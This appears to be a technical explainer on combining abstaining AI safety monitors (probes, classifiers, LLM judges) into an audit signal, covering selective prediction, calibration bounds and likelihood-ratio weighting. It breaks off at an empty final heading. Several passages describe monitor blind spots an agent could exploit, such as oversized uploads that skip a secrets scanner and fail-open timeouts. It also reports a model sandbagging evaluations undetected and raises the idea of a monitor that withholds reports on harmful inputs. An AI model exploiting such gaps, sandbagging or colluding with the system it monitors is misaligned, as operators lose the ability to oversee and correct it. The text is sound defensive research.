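# Combining abstaining specialist monitors into a single oversight signal

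## Monitors that can stay silent, and the decision they feed

A monitor is any automated system that evaluates an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activations. Companies that run large language models now tend to use several monitors at once, and many of these are *specialists*, which return a verdict only on the inputs they suit. A specialist is *awake* on an input when it returns a verdict and *silent* when it doesn't. The operator needs to combine the available verdicts into a single score or decision. This *combined signal* determines whether the operator allows an action, blocks it or sends it to a person for review.

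The theory comes from two branches of machine learning. Selective prediction is about when a classifier should abstain. Online learning deals with how to combine predictors whose reliability becomes clear only as outcomes arrive, and a line of work within it, dating from the 1990s, allows the predictors to abstain.

The practice is more recent. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), with GPT-5.6 the company added classifiers that read a model's activations for signs of cyber abuse. For the successor, GPT-6 Astra, it also deployed a system of classifiers that checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, passes tool calls (commands to run a program, fetch a page and so on) through a classifier, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced in August 2026 that most subscription plans would work this way by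 default. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) gives "guardrails", "safety classifiers" and "judges" as other names for monitors that check an agent's actions.

### Classifiers, probes and critics

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, here harmful and harmless, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. A very simple example is a secrets scanner, which looks for passwords and access keys in places where they should not be. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, describes the scanner as a table of regular expressions (templates for strings of characters), usually with an extra check for strings too random to be ordinary text. A classifier that needs much more computation is a second language model that reads the first model's inputs and outputs. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional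 Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the computation.

An activation probe avoids most of that cost. It is a small classifier, sometimes just a logistic regression, that takes as input a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes at every layer as it processes text. The model computes these anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains. The paper's probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has deployed such probes in Gemini.

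A probe can beat a much larger text-reading monitor on the probe's own subject. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters on more than a million labelled passages from agents' work. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in held-out traces, with its threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation traces. A monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%.

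A critic model describes the flaws it finds instead of returning a score. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) trained language models to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, human raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, though the models also reported bugs that did not exist. OpenAI later began using a critic daily to review code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this critic comments on 36% of the code changes that the company's Codex agent writes unaided, and that 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code.

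Engineers build narrow monitors partly because many need little enough compute to run on everything, and partly because a single job is easier to test. For example, OpenAI's Auto-review is a model that only approves or denies a coding agent's requests to act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where the agent may work freely. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that giving this "narrower job" to a separate model call makes the approval policy easier to evaluate and improve.

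Narrow monitors can perform worse outside the conditions they were built for. Kramár's team found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Mishra tested an open-source scanner that caught at least 99.76% of generated credentials in each of ten different contexts, but only 52.33% when the credential ended in a hyphen.

### What silence can mean

A verdict of "harmless" is a judgement on the input that should lower suspicion, though it can be wrong. A monitor's silence is not a judgement on the input, yet several widely used tools show the operator nothing in either case.

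GitHub's secrets scanner has a push protection feature meant to block code uploads that contain credentials. When it raises no alert, the upload may be clean, but GitHub's *Secret scanning detection scope* lists other explanations: the credential may be of an unsupported type, an access key's two halves may be in different files, or the scan may have run out of time. In public repositories, the feature also skips any upload over 50 MB. A Codex code review without comments is ambiguous too. OpenAI tuned the reviewer to raise few false alarms, accepting that it would miss some bugs, so the lack of comments can mean that nothing was wrong or that no suspected problem met the threshold for reporting. Its developers warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

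To prepare training data for their probe, Alfano's team had a language model label each passage by working through a fixed graph of policy questions. Where an answer was uncertain, the model could follow both branches. A passage was labelled "harmful" or "harmless" only if every branch followed led to the same label. Otherwise it stayed unlabelled and added nothing directly to the training loss. A pipeline of monitors needs the same third value in its records, and it helps to record which of four reasons applies: the input is out of scope, the monitor is uncertain, the monitor was not called, or it is withholding its output.

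Silence is least concerning when an action is outside the monitor's scope. A secrets scanner isn't designed to assess a command that deletes a database, so its silence there should hardly raise or lower the combined signal.

When a monitor abstains because its score falls near its decision boundary, that is a reason to examine the input more closely. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on their probe's score. They accept the probe's verdict above the upper threshold and below the lower one, and call a language model for scores in between, where the probe in effect abstains.

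A monitor is often silent because the operator didn't run it, to save money or time. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, a coding agent took 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and never reached Auto-review. Auto-review checked the other 720 and denied seven. Claude Code likewise lets file reads and edits within the project skip its action classifier. This kind of silence is only as reliable as the earlier judgement that a whole class of actions carries little risk. Cunningham and colleagues made the crudest such judgement in their experiments, counting any input that the cheap first monitor did not pass on as harmless.

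A monitor that times out also gives no verdict. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software for running probes on live models in which the operator chooses whether to let text through when a probe is late ("fail open") or block it ("fail closed"). This choice is a *fallback*, the pipeline's rule for cases that the verdicts do not settle. The fallback matters because the monitored system can sometimes cause a monitor to give no verdict. For example, an agent trying to get a password past a scanner with a size limit could make the upload too large to scan.

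The remaining possibility is that a monitor built from a capable language model recognises the harm and does not report it. The evidence for this is indirect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, in tests that pushed it to evade oversight, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. Astra was the model being monitored in those tests, not the monitor. But companies do build monitors from the same models they monitor (OpenAI's code reviewer and code writer share one underlying model), so a monitor could have the same ability. Such a monitor's abstentions would be concentrated on the harmful inputs it is meant to report.

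### A coding agent with four monitors

Suppose a coding agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 20 of which are harmful. Four monitors watch it, and people have time to audit 100 actions a day. An *audit* is a costly check, usually by a person or a stronger model, that reveals whether an action was harmful. The figures in this example are invented to illustrate the definitions.

| Monitor | Awake on | Actions a day | Coverage | Harmful actions among them |
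|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets scanner | text containing a string shaped like a credential | 200 | 2% | 3 |
| Activation probe | use of network or security tools, where its score is clearly high or low | 1,000 | 10% | 6 |
| Code critic | changes to code | 2,500 | 25% | 8 |
| General judge | everything | 10,000 | 100% | 20 |

A scan that finds no credential counts as silence, because it rules out only one kind of harm, and only in the formats the scanner has patterns for.

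*Coverage* is the share of inputs on which a monitor, or at least one monitor in a set, is awake. Suppose that 400 of the actions wake two of the three narrow monitors, that none wakes all three, and that two of those 400 are harmful. The narrow monitors then cover 3,300 actions between them, or 33%, including 15 of the harmful ones. Only the general judge is awake on the other five harmful actions. All four monitors together cover 100% of the actions, but that figure means little if the judge is poor at assessing, say, commands that change a production database. A *coverage gap* is a region of inputs on which no competent monitor is awake, and a monitor that is always awake can hide one by bringing coverage to 100%.

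*Recall* is the share of harmful cases that a signal flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. If the general judge flags 16 of the 20 harmful actions and 100 of the 9,980 harmless ones, its recall is 80% and its false-positive rate is 1%. Even at these rates, it raises 116 flags for 100 audits, and about six in seven of those flags are false alarms.

For specialists, it is important to state the denominator of each rate. Suppose the scanner flags all three harmful actions on which it is awake, along with 20 harmless ones that contain dummy keys. Its recall is 100% where it is awake and 15% over the whole day. Its false-positive rate is about 10% where it is awake and 0.2% over the day. All four numbers are correct, but comparing one monitor's rates where it is awake with another's over the whole day would be badly misleading.

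Measured rates for a real system are not far from the general judge's. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company's action classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls, and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. At those rates, the classifier would raise about 40 false alarms a day in the example and catch 16 or 17 of the 20 harmful actions. The false-positive figure is solid, but the miss rate is based on only 52 cases, about nine of them missed, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 9% and 30%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the classifier missed only 5.7%. The two sets test different kinds of harm, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about recall figures that come from synthetic cases alone, as most of those for Auto-review do.

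*Loss* measures how wrong a single prediction was. If a monitor gives an action a probability *p* of being harmful, a common choice is the log loss, which is −ln *p* if the action was harmful and −ln(1 − *p*) if it was harmless. For a harmful action, a judge that gives 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that gives 0.1 has a loss of 2.3. A monitor has no loss when it stays silent, so a scanner that stayed silent all year would have a total loss of zero. A monitor's loss therefore means little unless its coverage is reported too.

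Computing a loss also requires knowing whether the action was actually harmful, which in this example only audits can establish. If people picked their 100 actions at random, they would find a harmful one about once every five days. In practice, the combined signal has to determine most of what they audit, so it also affects what anyone learns about the monitors.

### Experts that may abstain

The mathematics for weighing such verdicts grew out of a problem called prediction with expert advice. In each round, a set of experts, which can be any programs, make predictions, and a learner combines these into its own prediction. The outcome then arrives, and the learner and every expert incur a loss. The learner keeps a *weight* for each expert, which sets how much that expert's prediction counts. After each round, it multiplies each weight by a factor, which is smaller for experts with larger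 losses. In a simple version, every expert starts with a weight of 1 and each mistake halves it, so ten mistakes leave less than a thousandth. *Regret* is the learner's total loss minus that of some comparison, traditionally the best single expert in hindsight. With log loss and equal starting weights, a standard algorithm keeps regret to at most ln *N* for *N* experts, for any sequence of outcomes, however long. For four experts that limit is about 1.4, less than the loss from the single bad miss above.

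Experts of this kind have to predict in every round, which is awkward for a narrow monitor. Blum (1997), in *Empirical Support for Winnow and Weighted-Majority Algorithms*, tested both experts that always predict and experts that can abstain, using a program that learned to fill in a professor's calendar. Each expert that always predicted looked at two features of a meeting, such as its type and the position of the attendees, and fell back on the most common outcome overall when it had never seen that pair of values. Each expert that could abstain, which Blum called a specialist, covered one specific pair of values, such as a meeting with graduate students, and abstained whenever that pair did not apply. By the last of 1,685 events, the larger version of the system had 59,731 specialists, of which 561 made a prediction.

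The specialists were right 63% of the time on average over four tasks, compared with 57% for the experts and 53% for the decision-tree system already in use. With a larger set of features, the specialists were right 65% of the time and the experts 63%. These results show that abstaining predictors work well, but they don't show that abstention caused the gain, because the specialist and expert methods also updated their weights differently.

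Blum's theoretical guarantee assumed that some specialists never make a mistake and that at least one of them is awake in every round, which no operator of monitors could promise. In the same year, Freund, Schapire and colleagues credited Blum with the framework and removed this assumption in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*. In their version, an adversary may choose which specialists are awake, what they predict and the outcome. Sleeping specialists incur no loss, and the algorithm leaves their weights unchanged. Because there may be no specialist that is always awake, the paper compares the learner's loss with that of the best fixed mixture of specialists instead of the best single one. Later authors often call such predictors *sleeping experts*.

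In both works, the outcome arrives after every round. The professor supplied it with no extra work by scheduling the meeting, but the people watching the coding agent can supply it for only 100 actions in 10,000.

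## Setting each monitor to speak only when it is reliable

Before an operator can weigh several monitors against one another, each monitor needs a rule for when to give a verdict. A secrets scanner has this rule built in, because it gives one only when it finds a string formatted like a credential. A probe or a language-model judge can score any input, so the operator has to decide which scores to trust. This problem is called selective prediction, or selective classification when the output is a category.

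*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a selective classifier as a pair (*f*, *g*). *f* gives a verdict on every input, and the selection rule *g* equals 1 where the classifier releases that verdict and 0 where it abstains. Coverage is the average value of *g*. The *selective risk* is the error rate on the inputs where *g* = 1, so withheld errors do not count.

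Usually *g* compares a confidence score with a threshold. A higher threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is informative, gives a lower error rate among the remaining verdicts. The *risk-coverage curve* plots the error rate against coverage across all thresholds. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. Its error rate was about 6.5% when it had to classify every photograph. When it could abstain, its error rate was 4.9% at 96% coverage, 1.5% at 85% and 0.9% at 79%.

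### The price of an abstention

An operator can choose a point on this curve by capping the error rate and maximising coverage, or by fixing a minimum coverage and minimising errors. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) also describes a third approach, which assigns a penalty to each abstention. This approach leads to Chow's 1970 rule, one of the field's oldest results.

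Suppose a wrong verdict has a loss of 1, a correct verdict has a loss of 0, and an abstention has a loss of *a*. If an input is harmful with probability *p*, the expected loss is 1 − *p* for the verdict "harmful" and *p* for "harmless". The monitor should give the verdict with the smaller expected loss if that loss is at most *a*, and abstain otherwise, which means abstaining when *a* < *p* < 1 − *a*. With *a* = 0.1, it abstains whenever the probability of harm is between 10% and 90%. If *a* is 0.5 or more, it never abstains, because the better verdict's expected loss is never above 0.5.

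A missed attack usually does far more harm than a false alarm. If the loss is *M* for a miss and *F* for a false alarm, the same comparison means the monitor should abstain when *a*/*M* < *p* < 1 − *a*/*F*. With *M* = 100, *F* = 1 and *a* = 0.5, that range runs from 0.5% to 50%, so the monitor should abstain even when it gives an action a 98% chance of being harmless.

Chow's proof assumes that the monitor uses the true value of *p*, but real monitors only estimate it. The penalties for errors and abstentions are also hard to specify, which is why Geifman and El-Yaniv prefer to set a target error rate. In the coding-agent example, the penalty for an abstention changes during the day, because there is only time to audit the first 100.

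### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

Under Chow's rule, a monitor abstains on ambiguous inputs, where the evidence fits either verdict. A command that copies a folder to an outside server could be a backup or a theft, and a monitor given only the command has no way to classify it reliably. Ruggieri and Pugnana distinguish this *ambiguity rejection* from *novelty rejection*, in which a model abstains because the input is unlike its training data.

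A confidence threshold is a poor way to detect novel inputs. If a classifier is pictured as a line between two clusters of training points, ambiguous points lie close to the line, but a point far from both clusters can also be far from the line. The classifier will then assign high confidence in a region where it had no training examples. Its estimate of *p* there is an extrapolation, so Chow's rule does not guard against errors on such points.

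Detecting new kinds of input requires a separate check on the input. One method estimates how common similar inputs were in the training data and abstains when they were too rare. Another trains a network to reconstruct familiar inputs and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign that the input is new. Kramár's team trained probes on short prompts, and even a limit on prompt length would have prevented many of the probes' bad verdicts on long ones.

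More context, such as the user's original request, can resolve an ambiguous case, but an unfamiliar type of input requires new labelled examples.

### What 300 cases without an error prove

A threshold may look good on past cases through luck, so the operator can fix the threshold, then run the monitor on labelled cases it was not trained on and count the errors *k* among the *n* cases where it did not abstain. If the true error rate were *b*, the probability of seeing *k* errors or fewer would be the sum of C(*n*, *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ for *j* from 0 to *k*. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate is the value of *b* that makes this probability equal to a small number *δ*. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true error rate is no higher than this bound.

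With no errors in 300 cases and *δ* = 0.05, the equation reduces to (1 − *b*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *b* ≈ 0.0099. The operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. A single error would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

This holds only if future cases and those 300 are random draws from the same source. A new version of the agent, a new group of users, or an attacker who has learned what the monitor misses can break that condition, and the calculation would not show that it had been broken.

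The bound also counts misses and false alarms together, which is dangerous when harm is rare. In the coding-agent example, 0.2% of actions are harmful, so a monitor that called everything harmless would have a 55% chance of classifying 300 random actions without an error. It would then qualify for a 1% bound that is true, despite having zero recall.

The operator needs 300 *harmful* cases without a miss to bound the miss rate at 1%. Random audits in the example find one harmful action every five days, so collecting 300 would take about four years. The operator can build synthetic attacks much faster, but the guarantee would then apply only to similar attacks.

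Trying many thresholds on the same cases and keeping the best one also invalidates the simple bound, because that threshold may have done well by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv limit the search to about log₂ *m* thresholds for *m* labelled cases and divide *δ* by that number. With 300 cases, they would try nine thresholds, and the bound for a perfect record would rise from 1% to 1.7%. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their method guaranteed with 99.9% confidence that the network's top five guesses would miss the correct label at most 2% of the time, at almost 60% coverage.

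Conformal methods can also set a monitor's threshold for speaking. They assume *exchangeability*, meaning that the calibration cases and the future case were equally likely to arrive in any order. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies this approach to language-model judges. For a target error rate *α*, it subtracts *α* from a running total for each correct verdict in the calibration set, adds 1 − *α* for each wrong one, and leaves the total unchanged for abstentions. It picks the loosest threshold at which the total is −1 or lower.

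For a 10% error target, *SCOPE* needs ten correct verdicts and no errors, whereas the Clopper–Pearson bound at 95% confidence needs 29. *SCOPE* needs fewer because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the error rate only on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, while the Clopper–Pearson bound holds for at least 95% of those sets. An operator who has only one calibration set and cannot risk an unlucky one has good reason to use the Clopper–Pearson bound, even though it requires more verdicts.

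### Language-model judges that abstain

Researchers have applied guarantees of this kind to language models that answer questions and to judges, which are models that evaluate other models' output. Judges are more similar to monitors than question-answering models are. In *Trust or Escalate* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Jung, Brahman and Choi had judges predict which of two responses people would prefer.

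The judges were overconfident. On one benchmark of chat responses, the gap between GPT-4-turbo's confidence and its rate of agreement with people averaged about 22 percentage points. A method called Simulated Annotators reduced this gap to under 10 points. The method prompts the judge five times, each time with examples of one person's past preferences, and averages the resulting probabilities.

They then set thresholds with *fixed-sequence testing*. The procedure starts from a very strict threshold and loosens it step by step, stopping before the upper bound on the error rate exceeds the target. Because the order of the tests is fixed in advance, the procedure does not need to divide *δ* among them. The team used 500 calibration cases, allowed a 10% chance of failure, and repeated each experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. When a cheap judge was unsure about a case, they passed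 it to a stronger one.

| Task | Target agreement with people | Splits that met the target, threshold set by face-value confidence | Splits that met the target, calibrated thresholds | Coverage, calibrated thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (TL;DR) | 90% | 42.0% | 90.8% | 55.7% |
| Chat responses (ChatArena) | 85% | 0.1% | 91.0% | 63.2% |

The face-value method used GPT-4 alone and accepted its verdict when its stated confidence reached the target. The calibrated judges met the target about as often as the theory guaranteed. They also tended to abstain on cases that people found hard. Human annotators agreed with each other 90% of the time on the pairs the judges evaluated and 82% of the time on the pairs the judges skipped. When the team calibrated on responses from one set of models and tested on responses from another, the guarantee still held in more than 90% of splits. This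 is encouraging, but switching models is a mild shift compared with introducing an attacker who is trying to fool the judge.

*SCOPE* improves the confidence score for the same kind of task. Judges often favour the first response, so the method runs the judge on each pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities. With a 10% error target, average error rates across four judges and three benchmarks were between 9.7% and 9.9%. Coverage varied much more, from 24.6% for the smallest judge on its hardest benchmark to 98.3% for a larger judge on an easier one. At a 5% target, coverage on the hardest benchmark fell to 1.8% for the smallest judge and 7.2% for the largest.

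When a judge is unsure because it lacks a fact, it can look the fact up. In Badshah, Emami and Sajjad's *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), judges decide whether answers to factual questions are correct. An unsure judge searches the web and tries again, and abstains only if it is still unsure. With a 20% error target, this raised one judge's coverage from 7% to 82% on a set of real search questions. The error rate stayed at or below the target on average in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and benchmark. It also stayed below the target when the team repeated the searches about three months later, although more than half of the pages in the top three results had changed.

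The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. It applies to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main method searches many pairs on the calibration data and picks the one with the highest coverage. The paper also reports a more conservative version that corrects for the search.

All these methods work best when higher confidence reliably means fewer errors. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that this relationship weakens when a judge has to choose among many candidates. The researchers compared pairs of confidence thresholds and counted how often the judge agreed with people less at the stricter threshold. For one large judge, this happened in 14% of pairs when it chose among five summaries and in 34% when it chose among 20. Random ordering would give about 50%.

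With ten candidates, single-threshold methods met the required agreement in only 48% to 79% of splits, short of the 90% target. The team instead narrowed the candidates to a shortlist that probably contains the best one, then let the judge choose from it or abstain. This method succeeded in 90% to 97% of splits and covered more cases.

The single-threshold failures are larger than expected from the mathematics. Fixed-sequence testing keeps its promised error level even when errors do not fall steadily with confidence, and that unevenness should mainly reduce coverage. Implementation details may therefore explain part of the shortfall. The weakening still matters for some monitors. It does not affect a monitor that outputs only "harmful" or "harmless", but it may affect one that must identify the harmful step in a 20-step transcript.

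None of these experiments involved detecting rare harm. Their error targets ranged from 5% to 30%, far looser than an operator would accept for missed attacks, and coverage often dropped sharply at the strictest targets. Most of the judges were small or old models by late 2026 standards, so coverage should be better with newer ones.

### Calibration of coding-agent monitors

The closest test on monitoring itself is *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring*, published by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research in July 2026. Sixteen language models scored 2,904 records of coding agents' work for severity, from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic). A language model created the test cases by inserting failures into real coding sessions. The failures were exposed credentials, exposed personal data, unauthorised deletions, ignored instructions and broader security problems.

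Claude Opus 4.8 was the best model at ranking records by severity. Its rank correlation with the reference scores was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. The best single judges were off by about 0.9 points on average. Accurate ranking is enough to pick the day's 50 worst records for review, but a rule that sends every score of 7 or above to a person also needs accurate scores.

The models used the scale very differently. In one case, an agent committed a website token of a type meant to be public to a configuration file. The reference score was 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 1, Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 3, and GPT-5.5 gave it 7. In another case, an agent was only supposed to fix a bug and write tests, but it ran a full production pipeline and changed live data. The reference score was 8. GPT-5.5 gave it 7, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2, on the grounds that the fix was correct and the system was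 internal. With an alert threshold of 7, GPT-5.5 would have raised a false alarm in the first case and caught the second, which Sonnet 4.6 would have missed.

Each model therefore needs its own threshold, and probably a separate one for each type of failure. Within a single model, the rank correlation varied by up to about 0.15 between failure types and the average error by up to about 0.9 points. Deletions were the easiest to score for nearly every model, and ignored instructions were the hardest for most. Extra reasoning before answering helped the small models but did little for the strongest ones.

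The reference scores also came from language models, which knew what failure had been inserted. Apollo Research's staff agreed with the scores in 99 of the 100 cases they checked by hand, but a bias shared by the reference models and the judges would make the judges look better than they are. Only 45 records had the top score of 10, so the results are weak evidence about catastrophic cases. The judges also had to score every record, so the study doesn't show how much their errors would fall if they could abstain.

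### Groups that abstention makes worse off

A threshold chosen to control the overall error rate can hide a problem within a subgroup. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets on which classifiers tend to learn misleading shortcuts. For example, a classifier may learn to detect fluid around the lungs by looking for the chest tube used to treat it, and then fail on patients not yet treated.

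Average accuracy rose with abstention on all five datasets, but abstention helped much less in the group where the classifier had been least accurate. On photographs of faces sorted by hair colour, accuracy in that group fell as the classifier abstained more. On online comments labelled toxic or not, a task close to monitoring, the group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On a language task, abstaining on half of all cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%.

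The *margin* explains this. It is the classifier's confidence when the classifier is right and the negative of its confidence when it is wrong. A threshold *τ* removes every case with a margin between −*τ* and *τ*. If most of a group's margins are negative, the cases that remain are mainly confident mistakes.

In an invented example, 95% of inputs have normally distributed margins with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1, and the other 5% have mean −0.5 and the same standard deviation. Without abstention, the classifier is right on 93% of the large group and 31% of the small one. An abstention threshold of 1 raises accuracy to 99% in the large group but lowers it to 18% in the small one. Overall accuracy rises from 90% to 97%, so an operator who looked only at that figure would miss the decline in the small group. If the small group were a type of attack that the monitor confidently mistook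 for ordinary work, raising the threshold would not help catch it.

Jones and colleagues found that training a classifier to minimise its loss on the worst-performing group largely removed the problem, but this requires group labels during training. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) reports a similar pattern for models that predict numbers. On insurance data, the minority group's error grew as a standard method abstained more, but stayed roughly flat under the paper's own method.

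A monitor can also abstain more often on some groups than on others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) attributes these disparities to uncertainty concentrated in under-represented groups, and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that confidence thresholds abstain most often on the smallest subgroups. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), which tested models that predict students' answers, abstention rates differed little by gender, at 19% to 22% for every group, but rose from 15–18% for younger students to 22–29% for older ones.

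A more direct remedy is to give each group its own threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions. When the mix of groups shifted after calibration, a single threshold exceeded the permitted error rate in up to 47% of trials. The paper's method sets thresholds for narrow groups and falls back on broader ones where a narrow threshold is unavailable or too strict. On one benchmark it eliminated these violations for two of three models, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, the models either abstained on everything or still made slightly too many errors.

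Separate guarantees also need far more labelled data. To be 95% confident in five group bounds at once, an operator can require 99% confidence in each. Bounding the miss rate at 1% then takes 459 harmful cases per group, with no misses. In the coding-agent example, with 20 harmful actions a day spread evenly over five types of harm, collecting these cases would take almost four months even if people found every harmful action.

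## Combining monitors from past cases, with and without labels

Once each monitor has a rule for when to give a verdict, the operator needs a rule for combining several verdicts on the same action into one score. If people have labelled past actions as harmful or harmless, the operator can derive this rule from probability theory. Without labels, the operator can still learn something about the monitors from how often they agree.

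### Adding up the evidence

The *likelihood ratio* of a verdict is its probability on a harmful action divided by its probability on a harmless one. The odds of harm are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a verdict equal the odds before it multiplied by the verdict's likelihood ratio.

In the coding-agent example, 20 of 10,000 actions are harmful, so the prior odds of harm are 1 to 499. Suppose the operator replaces the secrets scanner with a broader one that also matches patterns for dangerous commands, and that it flags 60% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. A flag from this scanner has a likelihood ratio of 60, so it raises the odds of harm to 60 to 499, a probability of about 10.7%. That is more than 50 times the prior probability, but about nine in ten flags are still false alarms.

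Suppose a second monitor, a probe that flags 40% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones (a ratio of 20), flags the same action. If the two monitors' verdicts are independent in the sense explained below, the odds of harm become 1,200 to 499, and the probability rises to about 71%.

With more monitors it is easier to add logarithms than to multiply ratios. For verdicts *v*₁ to *v*ₖ, the rule is:

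ln(posterior odds) = ln(prior odds) + Σ ln [P(*v*ᵢ | harmful) / P(*v*ᵢ | harmless)]

In the example, this is −6.21 + 4.09 + 3.00 = 0.88, which corresponds to odds of about 2.4 to 1. The combined signal is a weighted vote in which each verdict's weight is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio.

The sum is valid only under *conditional independence*. Among harmful actions, a flag from the scanner must not make a flag from the probe more or less likely, and the same must hold among harmless actions. Across all actions, the two monitors still tend to agree, because both flag harmful actions more often than harmless ones. If they also tend to make the same mistakes, the sum counts some of the evidence twice.

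A likelihood ratio does not depend on how common harm is, so the operator can measure it on a test set that is half harmful and supply the real base rate separately as the prior odds. This works only if the harmful test cases resemble real ones, which is doubtful for synthetic attacks.

Small test sets can also give a flag too much weight. If the scanner flagged none of 300 harmless test cases, its estimated false-positive rate would be zero and its ratio infinite, so a single flag would outweigh any amount of contrary evidence. A cautious operator can replace the zero with the Clopper–Pearson upper bound of about 1%, which brings the ratio back to 60.

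For a monitor that returns scores, the operator needs a ratio for every score. The operator can estimate it by smoothing the distributions of scores on harmful and harmless cases, then dividing the first by the second. With too little smoothing, the estimated ratio may fluctuate erratically, making a score of 7 appear more suspicious than a score of 8. Unless there is a good reason for such a reversal, it is safer to smooth more heavily or to require that the ratio never fall as the score rises.

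### Spending a fixed number of audits

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, identifies the best way to use these ratios. Among all rules with the same false-positive rate, the one with the highest recall flags every case whose likelihood ratio is above some threshold. (If many cases sit exactly at the threshold, the rule flags a random share of them.)

The proof uses a swap. Suppose a rule audits some actions with a likelihood ratio of 8 and skips others with a ratio of 37. The operator could replace a batch of the first kind with a batch of the second kind that contains the same number of harmless actions. The new batch would contain more than four times as many harmful actions, so the original rule was not the best one. The same ordering is best for a fixed number of audits, because an action with a higher ratio also has a higher probability of harm. The operator sorts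 the day's actions by likelihood ratio and audits from the top until the audits run out. An error in the prior odds doesn't change the order, so the operator still audits the same actions.

The table applies this to only the broader scanner and the probe, assuming they are conditionally independent. The counts are daily averages.

| Monitors that flag the action | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Likelihood ratio |
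|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4.8 | 2 | 1,200 |
| Scanner only | 7.2 | 98 | 37 |
| Probe only | 3.2 | 198 | 8 |
| Neither | 4.8 | 9,683 | 0.25 |

With 100 audits, the operator checks all seven actions that both monitors flag and 93 of the 105 that only the scanner flags. These audits find about 11 of the 20 harmful actions.

A common alternative is to treat an action as suspicious if any monitor flags it. In the example, this produces 313 flags. Auditing 100 of them at random finds only about five harmful actions, because most of the flags come from the less reliable monitor. Auditing all 313 would find 15. This rule is reasonable when there is capacity for many audits and each monitor looks for a different kind of harm, but false alarms accumulate as monitors are added. Ten independent monitors, each with a 1% false-positive rate, would together flag 9.6% of harmless actions, or about 950 a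 day.

Requiring both monitors to flag an action has the opposite fault. It uses only seven of the 100 audits and finds about five harmful actions.

Majority vote gives every monitor the same weight, which is correct only if their verdicts are equally informative. It works badly for specialists because a harmful action may fall within the competence of just one of them. Suppose the scanner flags an action and two other monitors call it harmless, with a likelihood ratio of 0.8 for each harmless verdict. A majority vote would clear the action, even though the combined likelihood ratio is still 38 and the probability of harm is about 7%, some 36 times the base rate.

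A trained combiner learns the weights from labelled cases. The usual choice is logistic regression, which also adds up weighted verdicts but fits all the weights together. If two monitors tend to flag the same actions, it can give each of them less weight, so the monitors don't have to be conditionally independent. But it requires labelled cases on which all the monitors ran, whereas the operator can measure each monitor's likelihood ratios on a different test set.

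*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) compared weighted and unweighted combinations on a related task. A language model wrote many answers to each exam or mathematics question, and 33 other models, called verifiers, scored the answers so that the system could pick one. The verifiers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points. Weighted combinations picked a correct answer up to 11.2 percentage points more often than a plain average of the scores.

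That comparison favours weighting, because the team fitted the weights using the correct labels for every answer in the test. When they used labels for only 1% of the data, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average. Reducing each score to a yes or no before fitting a logistic regression also lowered performance by 2.9 to 6.4 points on five benchmarks. An operator with plenty of labels should therefore keep the monitors' scores, and one with very few should be wary of a trained combiner.

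### Silence as evidence

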